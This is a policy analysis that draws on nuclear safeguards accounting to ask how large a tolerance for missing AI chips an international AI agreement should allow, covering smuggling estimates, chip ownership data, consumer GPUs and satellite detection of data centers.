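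Almost none of these cases led to a declared violation. Lyman attributes this to the IAEA's reluctance to treat an unresolved discrepancy as a breach of a safeguards agreement, which let some discrepancies stand for years or even decades. A low alarm threshold is of little use if an operator can exceed it for six years without consequences.

In practice, the attention a discrepancy attracted seems to have depended more on trust in the state than on the amount. In 2011 the IAEA found a 19.8 kg discrepancy in natural uranium at an Iranian laboratory, and was still pursuing it in 2013. That much natural uranium would contain about 0.14 kg of uranium-235, far less than the 75 kg that makes up one SQ of natural uranium. The inspectors had good reason to care, since the material came from past conversion experiments that bore on Iran's intentions. But the case suggests that a formal tolerance may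 matter less than the inspectors' other reasons for suspicion.

### Percentage limits and fixed limits

National regulators also have to decide how large a discrepancy to accept. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Throughput and Material Unaccounted For (MUF) or Inventory Difference (ID) Evaluations*, a training module for nuclear accountants, covers Chinese, Russian and US rules. It likens accounting at larger throughputs to shooting at the same target from 25, 100 and 300 meters. It also warns that once a limit set as a percentage of throughput exceeds an SQ, the ability to detect a significant loss can practically vanish while the plant is running normally.

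A 1% limit allows 8 kg of plutonium a year to go unaccounted for at a plant that processes 800 kg. That much plutonium comes from about 80 tons of spent fuel, a tenth of Rokkasho's annual capacity. The same percentage is therefore strict at a laboratory and nearly meaningless at a commercial plant. A percentage limit on missing chips would have the same flaw. If 10,000 missing chips were a dangerous quantity, a 1% limit would be too loose for any state with more than a million chips.

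The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead uses a fixed quantity, which is the same for large and small plants. For the most sensitive material, a plant needs a test with at least a 95% chance of detecting, within three working days, the sudden loss of five formula kilograms. Formula kilograms weight materials by how useful they are in a bomb, and five of them equal 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

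Large plants can meet such a rule because it applies to each step of the process separately. An operator who can't detect a loss of 2 kg in a plant's total throughput may be able to detect it in one tank or production line. The US Department of Energy, which has similar rules for its own sites, lets operators divide a plant into any number of units. The operator of a large plant pays more because it has more units to monitor.

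The commission's rule also sets an alarm threshold that depends on measurement error. A plant has to investigate any difference greater than both 25 grams and three standard deviations. A less accurate plant therefore gets a higher threshold, but it still has to detect a loss of five formula kilograms. If the operator also used three standard deviations as the threshold for that test, the standard deviation for each unit could be no more than about 1.08 formula kilograms. The fixed detection goal limits how much measurement error the operator can claim. An AI agreement could also combine an error-based alarm threshold with a fixed detection goal.

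### What grows with size in the model agreement

The IAEA's rules for states come from a model text, INFCIRC/153, or *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). It was written for countries without nuclear weapons that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of its quantities are the same for every state, and others grow with a state's nuclear industry.

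Under paragraph 28, the objective of safeguards is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities", but the text does not specify the amounts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an advisory group proposed the amounts in 1977 and that the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The amounts are the same for every state.

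Cochran's organization, the Natural Resources Defense Council, has argued that the SQs for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. By its estimates, a state with little technical skill would need 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb, and a highly skilled state only 3 kg. If the SQ varied between states, this difference would be a reason to make it smaller for the more advanced ones. The same may be true of chips, because developers with better algorithms can do more with the same hardware.

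Paragraph 37 is the closest the agreement comes to an allowance. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt material from safeguards, up to a total of 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium, 10 tons of natural uranium and lightly depleted uranium, 20 tons of more depleted uranium, and 20 tons of thorium. These limits apply to the whole state, however large its industry. The IAEA's Board of Governors can raise them, but only "for uniform application".

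Material counts toward the allowance according to how dangerous it is. A kilogram of plutonium counts in full. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 4% is multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment, which makes it count as 0.008 kg, so 125 kg uses up the same 1 kg allowance. H100-equivalents similarly weight chips by speed. For plutonium, the allowance is an eighth of an SQ, so a state could not make a bomb from its exempt plutonium alone.

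Inspection effort does grow with size. Paragraph 80 limits the number of days that inspectors can spend on routine inspections of each plant in a year. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the limit is

inspector-days = 30 × √Q

with a floor of 450 days, where Q is the plant's inventory or yearly throughput, whichever is larger. Q is in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are ordinary kilograms. A plant the size of Karlsruhe, with a throughput of 300 kg, would have a limit of about 520 days. For Rokkasho, with about 8,000 kg, it would be about 2,680. Rokkasho's throughput is 27 times as large, but inspectors could spend only five times as many days there.

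Plants that handle less sensitive material, such as those that make ordinary reactor fuel, have a limit of 100 + 0.4 × Q days. For low-enriched uranium, Q is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant that makes 200 tons a year of fuel enriched to 3% would have a limit of 172 days, and one that makes 600 tons would have a limit of 316. Each reactor has a limit of 50 days, whatever its size.

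These limits protect operators from excessive inspection, and paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep inspections to the minimum needed. But a fixed detection goal requires the number of random checks to grow in proportion to the register. An inspection budget that grows with the square root of the stock would fall further behind as the stock grew, unless inspectors found more efficient methods. An agreement with such limits could therefore set the same detection goal for every state and still allow larger losses to go undetected in large states.

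A state's total tolerance also grows with the number of areas in which its material is counted. Under paragraph 30, the agency reports the material unaccounted for (MUF), with its limits of accuracy, for each material balance area, which may be a whole plant or part of one. Inspectors have also applied the one-SQ goal to each area rather than to the country as a whole. A state with 20 areas could in theory lose a little less than one SQ from each, and so nearly 20 in total, without exceeding the goal anywhere. An AI agreement would have the same loophole if it set a detection goal for each data center but none for the state.

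The model agreement does not state an acceptable amount of MUF. Paragraph 68 requires a state to report without delay if it thinks it may have lost more nuclear material than a certain limit. The agency negotiates that limit with each state in "subsidiary arrangements", so it can differ between states. Paragraph 46 ties the size of each area to the accuracy of its accounts, and the agency can divide a plant into smaller areas if its accounts are too uncertain. Paragraph 81 lets inspectors consider the quality of a state's accounting when they decide how often to visit, which gives states a reason to keep good records.

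States with almost no nuclear material get separate relief under a small quantities protocol. It suspends most of the IAEA's detailed procedures for a state whose holdings are below the limits in paragraph 37 and that has no material in a nuclear facility. The original version, from the 1970s, spared states from making an initial declaration and from routine inspection, so the agency had little means of checking that they were below the limits. In 2005 the Board of Governors revised the protocol to require an initial declaration and allow inspections, and it stopped offering the protocol to states that had or were planning a nuclear facility.

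An AI agreement could similarly exempt states with few chips from most of its paperwork. The nuclear experience suggests that these states should still submit a first declaration and let inspectors check it.

### How inspectors coped with large plants

Inspectors responded to the problem at large plants mostly by adding other measures, such as more frequent inventories. If the error is proportional to throughput, a monthly balance would reduce Miller's 246 kg to about 20 kg, and a weekly one would reduce it to less than 5 kg, which would be enough to catch the sudden theft of one SQ. But Lyman points out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators cannot stop for one every week. They have to estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, which adds error. Frequent balances also help less against a thief who takes a little each week, because systematic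 errors build up over the year along with the thefts.

At Tokai, inspectors verified an interim inventory every month. Ehinger and Johnson report that near-real-time accounting was studied there from 1978 but not adopted until 1991. A major obstacle was that the operator had no reliable estimates of its measurement errors, which inspectors needed to set a sound alarm threshold.

Another remedy was to monitor the process itself. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. They had no independent instruments, but an operator faking a transfer would have had to falsify several charts consistently. At Rokkasho, the IAEA judged that a little under 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels mattered for safeguards, and it helped calibrate those. Under this kind of monitoring, someone diverting material has to make the volumes, densities and timing of each transfer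 look normal, as well as the final balance.

Seals and cameras reduce how much material inspectors need to remeasure. If the seal on a store is intact and camera footage shows that no one has entered, inspectors can rely on the previous measurement. Some reprocessing plants use seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the pools where spent fuel arrives. According to Kuperman and colleagues, many other parts of these plants have too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover.

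More than 50 experts from five countries and two international bodies worked from 1988 to 1992 on how to safeguard large reprocessing plants. The IAEA's Rokkasho project eventually had about 35 people. The agency, the Japanese government and the plant's operator shared the cost, so the state that wanted the large plant paid for part of the extra inspection. Inspectors had little say in the original design of the Tokai plant, and Ehinger and Johnson found that adding data cables once it was finished was nearly impossible. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) encourages designers to plan for inspection from the start, although this is voluntary.

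The agency answers critics such as Miller by saying that accounting is only one layer of safeguards. The model agreement calls accounting a measure of "fundamental importance" and names containment and surveillance as important complements. Shirley Johnson, former head of the IAEA's Rokkasho safeguards project, wrote that a 1% error there comes to 80 kg, or ten SQs, and that the agency therefore requires additional measures, many of which it could carry out in random inspections at short notice.

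Johnson's 80 kg is one standard deviation, so it is consistent with Miller's larger figure, which is for a loss that inspectors could detect reliably. Johnson acknowledged that an error of 0.7 to 0.8% would still leave the agency far from its goal. At 0.7%, the smallest loss inspectors could detect in a yearly balance would be about 184 kg.

Adding cameras, seals and process monitors to accounting is sound in principle, because a thief who has to get past all of them is more likely to get caught. The size of this benefit is harder to estimate, because accounting yields a probability of detection but a camera's value depends on whether it covers the right door. Lyman found no report claiming that Rokkasho's system could meet the detection goals. Nine years later, Kuperman and colleagues concluded that it could not. They regard surveillance as a complement to better accounting, not a substitute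 for it.

The IAEA has also relaxed some inspections. Under "integrated safeguards", which 47 states had implemented by 2010, it can do less accounting at a state's declared plants once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The reasoning is that stolen material is of little use without a secret plant to process it. Kuperman and colleagues reply that the agency may miss a secret plant, or that the state may send the material abroad. The relaxation depends on evidence about a state's conduct, not on the size of its economy.

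### Where the comparison with chips fails

Much of the error in nuclear accounting has no equivalent in a chip register, because chips do not stick to the inside of gloveboxes, dissolve in waste or decay into another element. In other respects chips are harder to account for. When plutonium was missing at Tokai, investigators knew which building to search, and they recovered most of it by taking the equipment apart. A missing chip could be in another city or another country. Inspectors would also have far more sites to watch. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and MOX plants operating worldwide, while an AI agreement would have to cover thousands of data centers. No inspectorate could spend 15 years designing a system for each one, so the agreement would need a standard method.

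Taking inventories more often would also help less with chips than it does at a reprocessing plant. Most of the uncertainty at a plant comes from the material passing through, and a shorter period means less material per balance. A state's chips mostly stay in place for years. Monthly balances would help inspectors notice new losses quickly, but would not find chips already missing at the first count. Old discrepancies would matter less over time than they do with plutonium, because chips wear out and newer ones overtake them, whereas plutonium that disappeared in 1977 is still usable in a bomb.

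Hidden chips would also give inspectors a different kind of warning than hidden plutonium. According to Cochran, the IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. The finished bomb can then sit in storage and give off few signs. Chips need no conversion, so a government could start using them at once, but a large training run would use electricity and cooling for weeks or months, which gives inspectors a chance to find it by other means. The one-month deadline for detecting missing plutonium therefore can't be applied to chips without working out how long a given number of chips would take to do something dangerous.

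The dangerous quantity is also less stable for chips than for plutonium. Experts disagree about the SQ by a factor of eight, but the physics of a plutonium bomb has not changed since the advisory group chose its numbers. The number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system depends on the chips and algorithms, both of which keep improving. A detection goal set as a fixed number of chips would need regular revision, probably downward.

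The nuclear system also left out the states that matter most for this question. *Beyond the Traditional NPT/IAEA Framework*, from the US Office of Technology Assessment, lists the reprocessing plants of the mid-1990s. The two at La Hague in France could together process 1,600 tons a year, twice Rokkasho's capacity, and Britain and Russia also had large plants. The treaty did not require these countries, as nuclear-weapon states, to put their plants under IAEA safeguards, and France and Britain voluntarily accepted only limited inspection. The one-SQ goal was uniform only among states that had given up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to bind the states with the most chips, and the IAEA's record contains no example of powerful states accepting the same limit as everyone else.

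## How many AI chips are unaccounted for, and whether the number follows the economy

The case for giving large economies a larger tolerance assumes that they lose track of more chips. No inspector has tested this, but researchers have estimated how many AI chips companies have sold, who bought them, and how many were smuggled into China.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. That figure is their judgment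 rather than a calculation, and elsewhere in the paper they say that anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they must be H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Google's newest chip in the tally counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a million H100e could be as few as 430,000 physical chips.

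The unit in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also differs slightly from the one in the MIRI draft treaty. Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision where it can, while the treaty compares them at 16-bit. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip with the H100's 16-bit speed but no 8-bit mode would count as one H100e under the treaty and apparently about half of one in Epoch AI's tally.

Epoch AI "traced" chips to buyers by estimation, not by checking anyone's inventory. According to its *Methodology*, it estimated the number of chips sold from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, then divided them among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. Nvidia, for example, has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. For the cloud company CoreWeave, Epoch AI used the power capacity that the company reports to investors.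 It counted the remaining chips as "Other".

The traced chips belong to a handful of big American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Many chips in the "other" category belong to smaller cloud companies, national computing projects and laboratories, which buy too little to stand out in Nvidia's accounts, so being in that category does not mean a chip is lost.

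The errors in the tally are as large as the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten infer. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. In April 2026, Epoch AI also found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. According to its *Changelog*, this had inflated that category and the world total by about 1 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say whether they took their figures before or after the correction. If they took them before, the "other" category should be about 2.4 million, so fewer chips could be missing.

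Chips in transit are another source of error. The tally counts a chip when the chipmaker books the revenue, but assembling, delivering and installing a server can take weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled during 2025 and finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures imply sales of roughly 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. A one-month delay would leave about 1.5 million H100e bought but not yet switched on. A treaty register would have the same problem on the day of each count. This error grows with a state's purchases and mostly disappears when the chips arrive.

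A full accounting also requires knowing where each chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 15% of the 20.2 million H100e. The other 17 million or so have no confirmed location in Epoch AI's data. Most are surely in ordinary data centers, and the owners know where they are. The 15% is what outsiders can find from permits and satellite images, and a government that can demand inventories would do far better.

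These figures are also nearly a year old, and the stock has grown quickly. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those in 2025, the world will have more than 50 million H100e by the end of the year. An unaccounted share of 5% would then grow from 1 million H100e to about 2.7 million.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

Most documented cases of missing chips involve China, which has been unable to buy the most advanced American AI chips legally since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median is about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries and send them on to China.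 In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers, and re-export some of the chips. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data unreliable.

Epoch AI estimated both how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains and how many were resold in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then reach a buyer there. For diversions, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up about 90% of this total, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI then discounted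 for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled the result up to cover undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

For resales, it multiplied the number of vendors in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between 204 and 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that reach buyers without a vendor. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100e. Combining the two models gave a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

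The agreement between the models is only mildly reassuring. Their intervals run from 180,000 to 1.6 million and from 230,000 to 2.3 million, which are so wide that they were very likely to overlap. Averaging the two models narrows the interval, which is justified only if their errors are independent. But both models depend on which smugglers journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

The largest unknown is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of it, with a median of 25%. This is an estimate by analogy, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that it makes a big difference whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. If the known cases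 amount to 282,000 H100e, the total would be 564,000 with half hidden and 2.8 million with 90% hidden.

Tavenner also cites an unnamed estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. This could be Epoch AI's median of 466,000 physical chips. It could also be the 452,000 H100e that Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, arrived at by starting from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projecting it forward. In either case, it is not a new independent estimate. Epoch AI's comparison puts the three original estimates side by side:

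| Estimate | Period | Physical chips, median and 90% interval | H100e, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, not far above the CNAS figure. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from adding a second year and converting to H100e. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each of which counts as more than two H100e.

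Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips at the price in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 80,000. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, since customs categories are broad and two countries can classify the same shipment differently. For example, OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) has to use a category covering processors and controllers in general as a proxy for AI chips to estimate $304 billion of imports for 2023.

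If the servers were smuggled, China's customs service recorded them but the exporting country did not. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so the buyers have little reason to hide them from their government. American export officials can't account for the 660,000 H100e, but Chinese companies presumably know where most of them are.

Under an AI agreement, China could declare these chips, and inspectors could use serial numbers to match them to the ones missing from Malaysia. The chips would form a hidden reserve only if China's government kept them off its register. Smuggling estimates therefore roughly indicate how many chips China could leave undeclared, but are little help in estimating how many it has lost.

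Chips can also be missing from the usual counts without being lost. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 is as fast as an H100 by Epoch AI's measure, so this stockpile is nearly as large as the median estimate of all smuggling through 2025. An agreement would need to specify whose register should include such chips.

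### Whether the gaps follow GDP

Testing whether the number of unaccounted chips follows the economy requires each state's GDP, its chip stock and the number of chips it can't account for. GDP is easy to find. Chip stocks by country are harder to find because the ownership tally lists chips by the company that owns them, not by the country they are in, and there are very few estimates of unaccounted chips.

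Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer estimate based on customs records, published in October 2026. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Of the 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, these shares would put about 14.5 million in the United States, 2 million in China, and 3.6 million in the rest of the world. The ownership data give a similar figure for China of about 1.8 million, made up of 1.12 million H100e bought openly and 660,000 smuggled.

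*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count of known computing clusters, put the United States' share of total computing performance at about 75% and China's at 15%. Such counts probably miss more in China than elsewhere. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its cluster figures for China as lower bounds because little information is public.

| State | GDP, 2024 | Chip stock, end of 2025 | Evidence of unaccounted chips |
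|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $29 trillion | About 14.5 million H100e | No national estimate |
| China | $19 trillion | About 2 million H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e smuggled in by the end of 2025 |
| India | $3.9 trillion | Unknown; part of the 3.6 million elsewhere | No national estimate |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.5 trillion | Unknown; part of the 3.6 million elsewhere | No national estimate |
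| Malaysia | $0.4 trillion | Unknown; part of the 3.6 million elsewhere | About 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) allegedly missing from Megaspeed by November 2025; a $3.2 billion trade gap for 2024 and 2025 |

The GDP figures in the table are rounded and use market exchange rates. An entry of "No national estimate" does not mean that few chips are missing, and nobody seems to have looked for missing chips in the United States the way journalists have in Southeast Asia.

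GDP is a poor guide to chip stocks even for the two largest economies. The American economy is about 1.6 times the size of China's, but the United States has about seven times as many chips. The United Arab Emirates could become a more extreme case. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a 2025 deal that would let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If each counted as 2.2 H100e, like the chips missing from Megaspeed, one year's imports would equal about half of China's stock at the end of 2025, although the UAE's economy is about a thirty-fifth the size of China's. The deal was a plan, so it doesn't show how many chips have arrived.

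GDP seems to be an even worse guide to missing chips. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, most or all of them in Malaysia. The American economy is about 70 times the size of Malaysia's, so if the United States had lost chips in the same proportion to its GDP, it would be missing 7.7 million H100e, more than half of its stock. That is very unlikely, because five companies with detailed asset records own most of that stock. However, the comparison relies on a single unproven case, and some of Megaspeed's missing chips may be in a warehouse.

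The evidence that losses grow with the number of chips is a little better, at least for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's median estimates are that smugglers took 159,000 H100e to China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. New compute worldwide grew about 2.7-fold over the same period, so smugglers took between 3% and 4% of it in both years. China's economy grew by about 5%. But two uncertain data points can't establish a trend, and in 2025 the US government gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers by restricting Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls.

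Even if total losses grow with total sales, states do not lose chips in proportion to their stocks. According to Epoch AI, most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. A state's position on these routes probably predicts its losses better than the size of its economy or chip stock.

US officials also don't seem to think that the risk of diversion follows the size of a country's economy. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires new licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule did not add this requirement for India, Japan or Germany, which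 all have larger economies than any of the five. Geography doesn't fully explain the choice either, because Brazil is on the list with four Southeast Asian countries.

The rule is weak evidence about actual losses. It reflects a judgment about who might pass chips to China, made by a government trying to prevent that. Investigators also find more smuggling where they look for it. The pattern could change under an AI agreement. If China joined and could buy monitored chips legally, dealers in Malaysia would have less reason to divert chips there. The strongest demand for smuggled chips might then come from anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring, wherever they were.

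Large states may also have many unaccounted-for chips that nobody has noticed. The million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten infer would be about 7% of the US stock if they were all in the United States, and about 28% of the stock outside the United States and China if they were all there. The public data don't support either extreme over the other.

Assigning a missing chip to a state is difficult. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company with data centers in Malaysia and an American supplier, and its missing chips may be in China. Large American companies own at least 15.7 million H100e, but only about 14.5 million are in the United States, so more than a million H100e are probably abroad. If chips were counted by location, a data center that an American company runs in Malaysia would add to Malaysia's stock and to any shortfall there. Counting by who can use the chips would give another answer.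 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both the chips in China and those abroad that Chinese users can reach remotely.

The available evidence does not support using GDP to set an alarm threshold. It gives somewhat more support to a threshold based on a state's chip stock. A state on a smuggling route could exceed that threshold by a wide margin, but this is acceptable for an alarm threshold because inspectors should investigate when 37% of a company's imports are missing.

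### Gaming cards and office computers

All of these counts exclude consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only "dedicated AI accelerators", but the graphics cards in gaming computers can also train and run AI models. Large economies can argue for a larger tolerance because their citizens own millions of capable cards, and no government could list them all.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that data-center chips would be about three times as fast as high-end consumer cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. The best gaming cards might therefore each count as roughly a third of an H100e. They cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips, so in theory they are three to six times as cost-effective as those chips.

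There seems to be no reliable public count of capable gaming cards in use. Suppose there are 100 million worldwide, and the average card has a tenth of an H100e of capacity because most are older or cheaper than the best ones. Together they would have 10 million H100e, half the capacity of all the AI chips in Epoch AI's tally. If each country's share of the cards matched its share of world GDP, the United States would have about 2.6 million H100e in gaming cards, China 1.7 million, India 350,000 and Malaysia just under 40,000. Counting these cards would nearly double China's total stock.

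Office computers are slower, but there are more of them. Microsoft requires laptops in its Copilot+ line to have an AI processor that performs at least 40 trillion operations a second, about a fiftieth of an H100's 8-bit speed. A hundred million such laptops would add about 2 million H100e on paper, though training a large model on them would be impractical.

Consumer hardware is probably the only chip stock that follows the economy, because households and offices buy it out of their income. It is also the hardest to turn into a hidden reserve. A government that wanted 100,000 H100e would have to collect at least 300,000 high-end cards, then deal with unsuitable software, awkward shapes and limited memory. IAPS thinks engineers could manage these problems with substantial effort. It cites reports that Chinese workshops already refit gaming cards for AI work, and estimates that a well-funded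 buyer could gather hundreds of thousands or millions of cards over ten years. Buying them would be more practical than taking them from people's homes, but sales records might reveal purchases on that scale.

Most proposals leave these cards out because counting them would cost a great deal and reveal little. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them to further research. US export rules largely exempt them because their makers don't design or market them for data centers. IAPS recommends keeping this distinction for now, because chip designers could get around any technical definition proposed so far. It also recommends that officials monitor sales and end the exemption for any future card well suited to large AI workloads.

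The MIRI draft's limit on clusters offers another way to handle gaming cards. A high-end card has a third of the capacity of an H100, so 48 of them reach the limit of 16 H100s. A household with one or two cards would be far below the limit, but a company that linked 50 would have to declare them. As cards get faster, fewer will fit under the limit, so the rule may eventually apply to small offices and serious hobbyists.

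Most of the dispute over large consumer bases depends on what counts as an AI chip. If an agreement counted every capable card, the United States would need an allowance of perhaps 2.6 million H100e, 260 times the detection goal of 10,000 used in earlier examples. If it counted only accelerators and large clusters, the United States would not need this allowance, but inspectors would still have to watch for bulk purchases of cards. Leaving out gaming cards would not help a state that had lost track of chips in its data centers.

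## How large a hidden reserve could go unnoticed, and what it could do

If a government leaves chips off its register, inspectors may still find the buildings where the chips are running. The size of the smallest site they can find limits how low a detection goal can realistically be set. The goal also needs to reflect what the chips could do before someone found them.

### Finding data centers from outside

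Large data centers are easiest to recognize by their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and a site with 10,000 H100e must remove about 10 megawatts (MW) of it. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that operators at this scale install cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and a row of towers looks odd beside a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

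In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size.

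Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also expect small sites to be hard to detect because their cooling equipment looks ordinary.

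| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | How common the equipment is on US commercial buildings | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square meters | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of all buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
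| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of all buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

By these figures, cooling towers on smaller buildings are about as rare as central chillers, so the 10 MW site stands out by the size of its equipment rather than by rarity alone. It needs tall towers on the ground, while other commercial buildings often have small units on the roof. The chillers for 1,000 H100e look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, so roughly 177,000 had central chillers and 2.5 million had packaged units.

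Electricity records have a similar problem. Chips draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do many other facilities. An inspector looking for steady loads of 10 MW would also find smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. At 1 MW they would also find hotels and cold-storage warehouses, and at 0.1 MW, millions of American businesses. Inspectors can buy satellite images without anyone's permission, but they need the local utility's cooperation to see electricity records.

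Combining the two methods narrows the search, but probably by less than multiplying the percentages would suggest, because buildings with big chillers also tend to use a lot of power. These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect the upper end to be difficult. Their rough upper bound on a single hidden cluster is about a million H100e, the amount they think nobody could trace to an owner.

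The limits will also rise as chips improve, because satellite images and electricity records show how much power a site uses, not how fast it computes. If new chips do twice as much work per watt as an H100, a 10 MW site will hold 20,000 H100e. To detect 10,000 H100e, inspectors would then have to find 5 MW sites, a size range in which Clymer's test had no examples.

### Whether a large economy is harder to search

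A larger economy has more hospitals, warehouses and supermarkets, so a small data center there is harder to pick out. If the number of buildings with central chillers is proportional to GDP, Malaysia has about 2,500, a seventieth of the number in the United States. Suppose each country has one hidden site of 1,000 H100e, and inspectors can visit 500 randomly chosen buildings of this kind in each country every year. Each year, they would have a 20% chance of finding the Malaysian site and a 0.3% chance of finding the American one.

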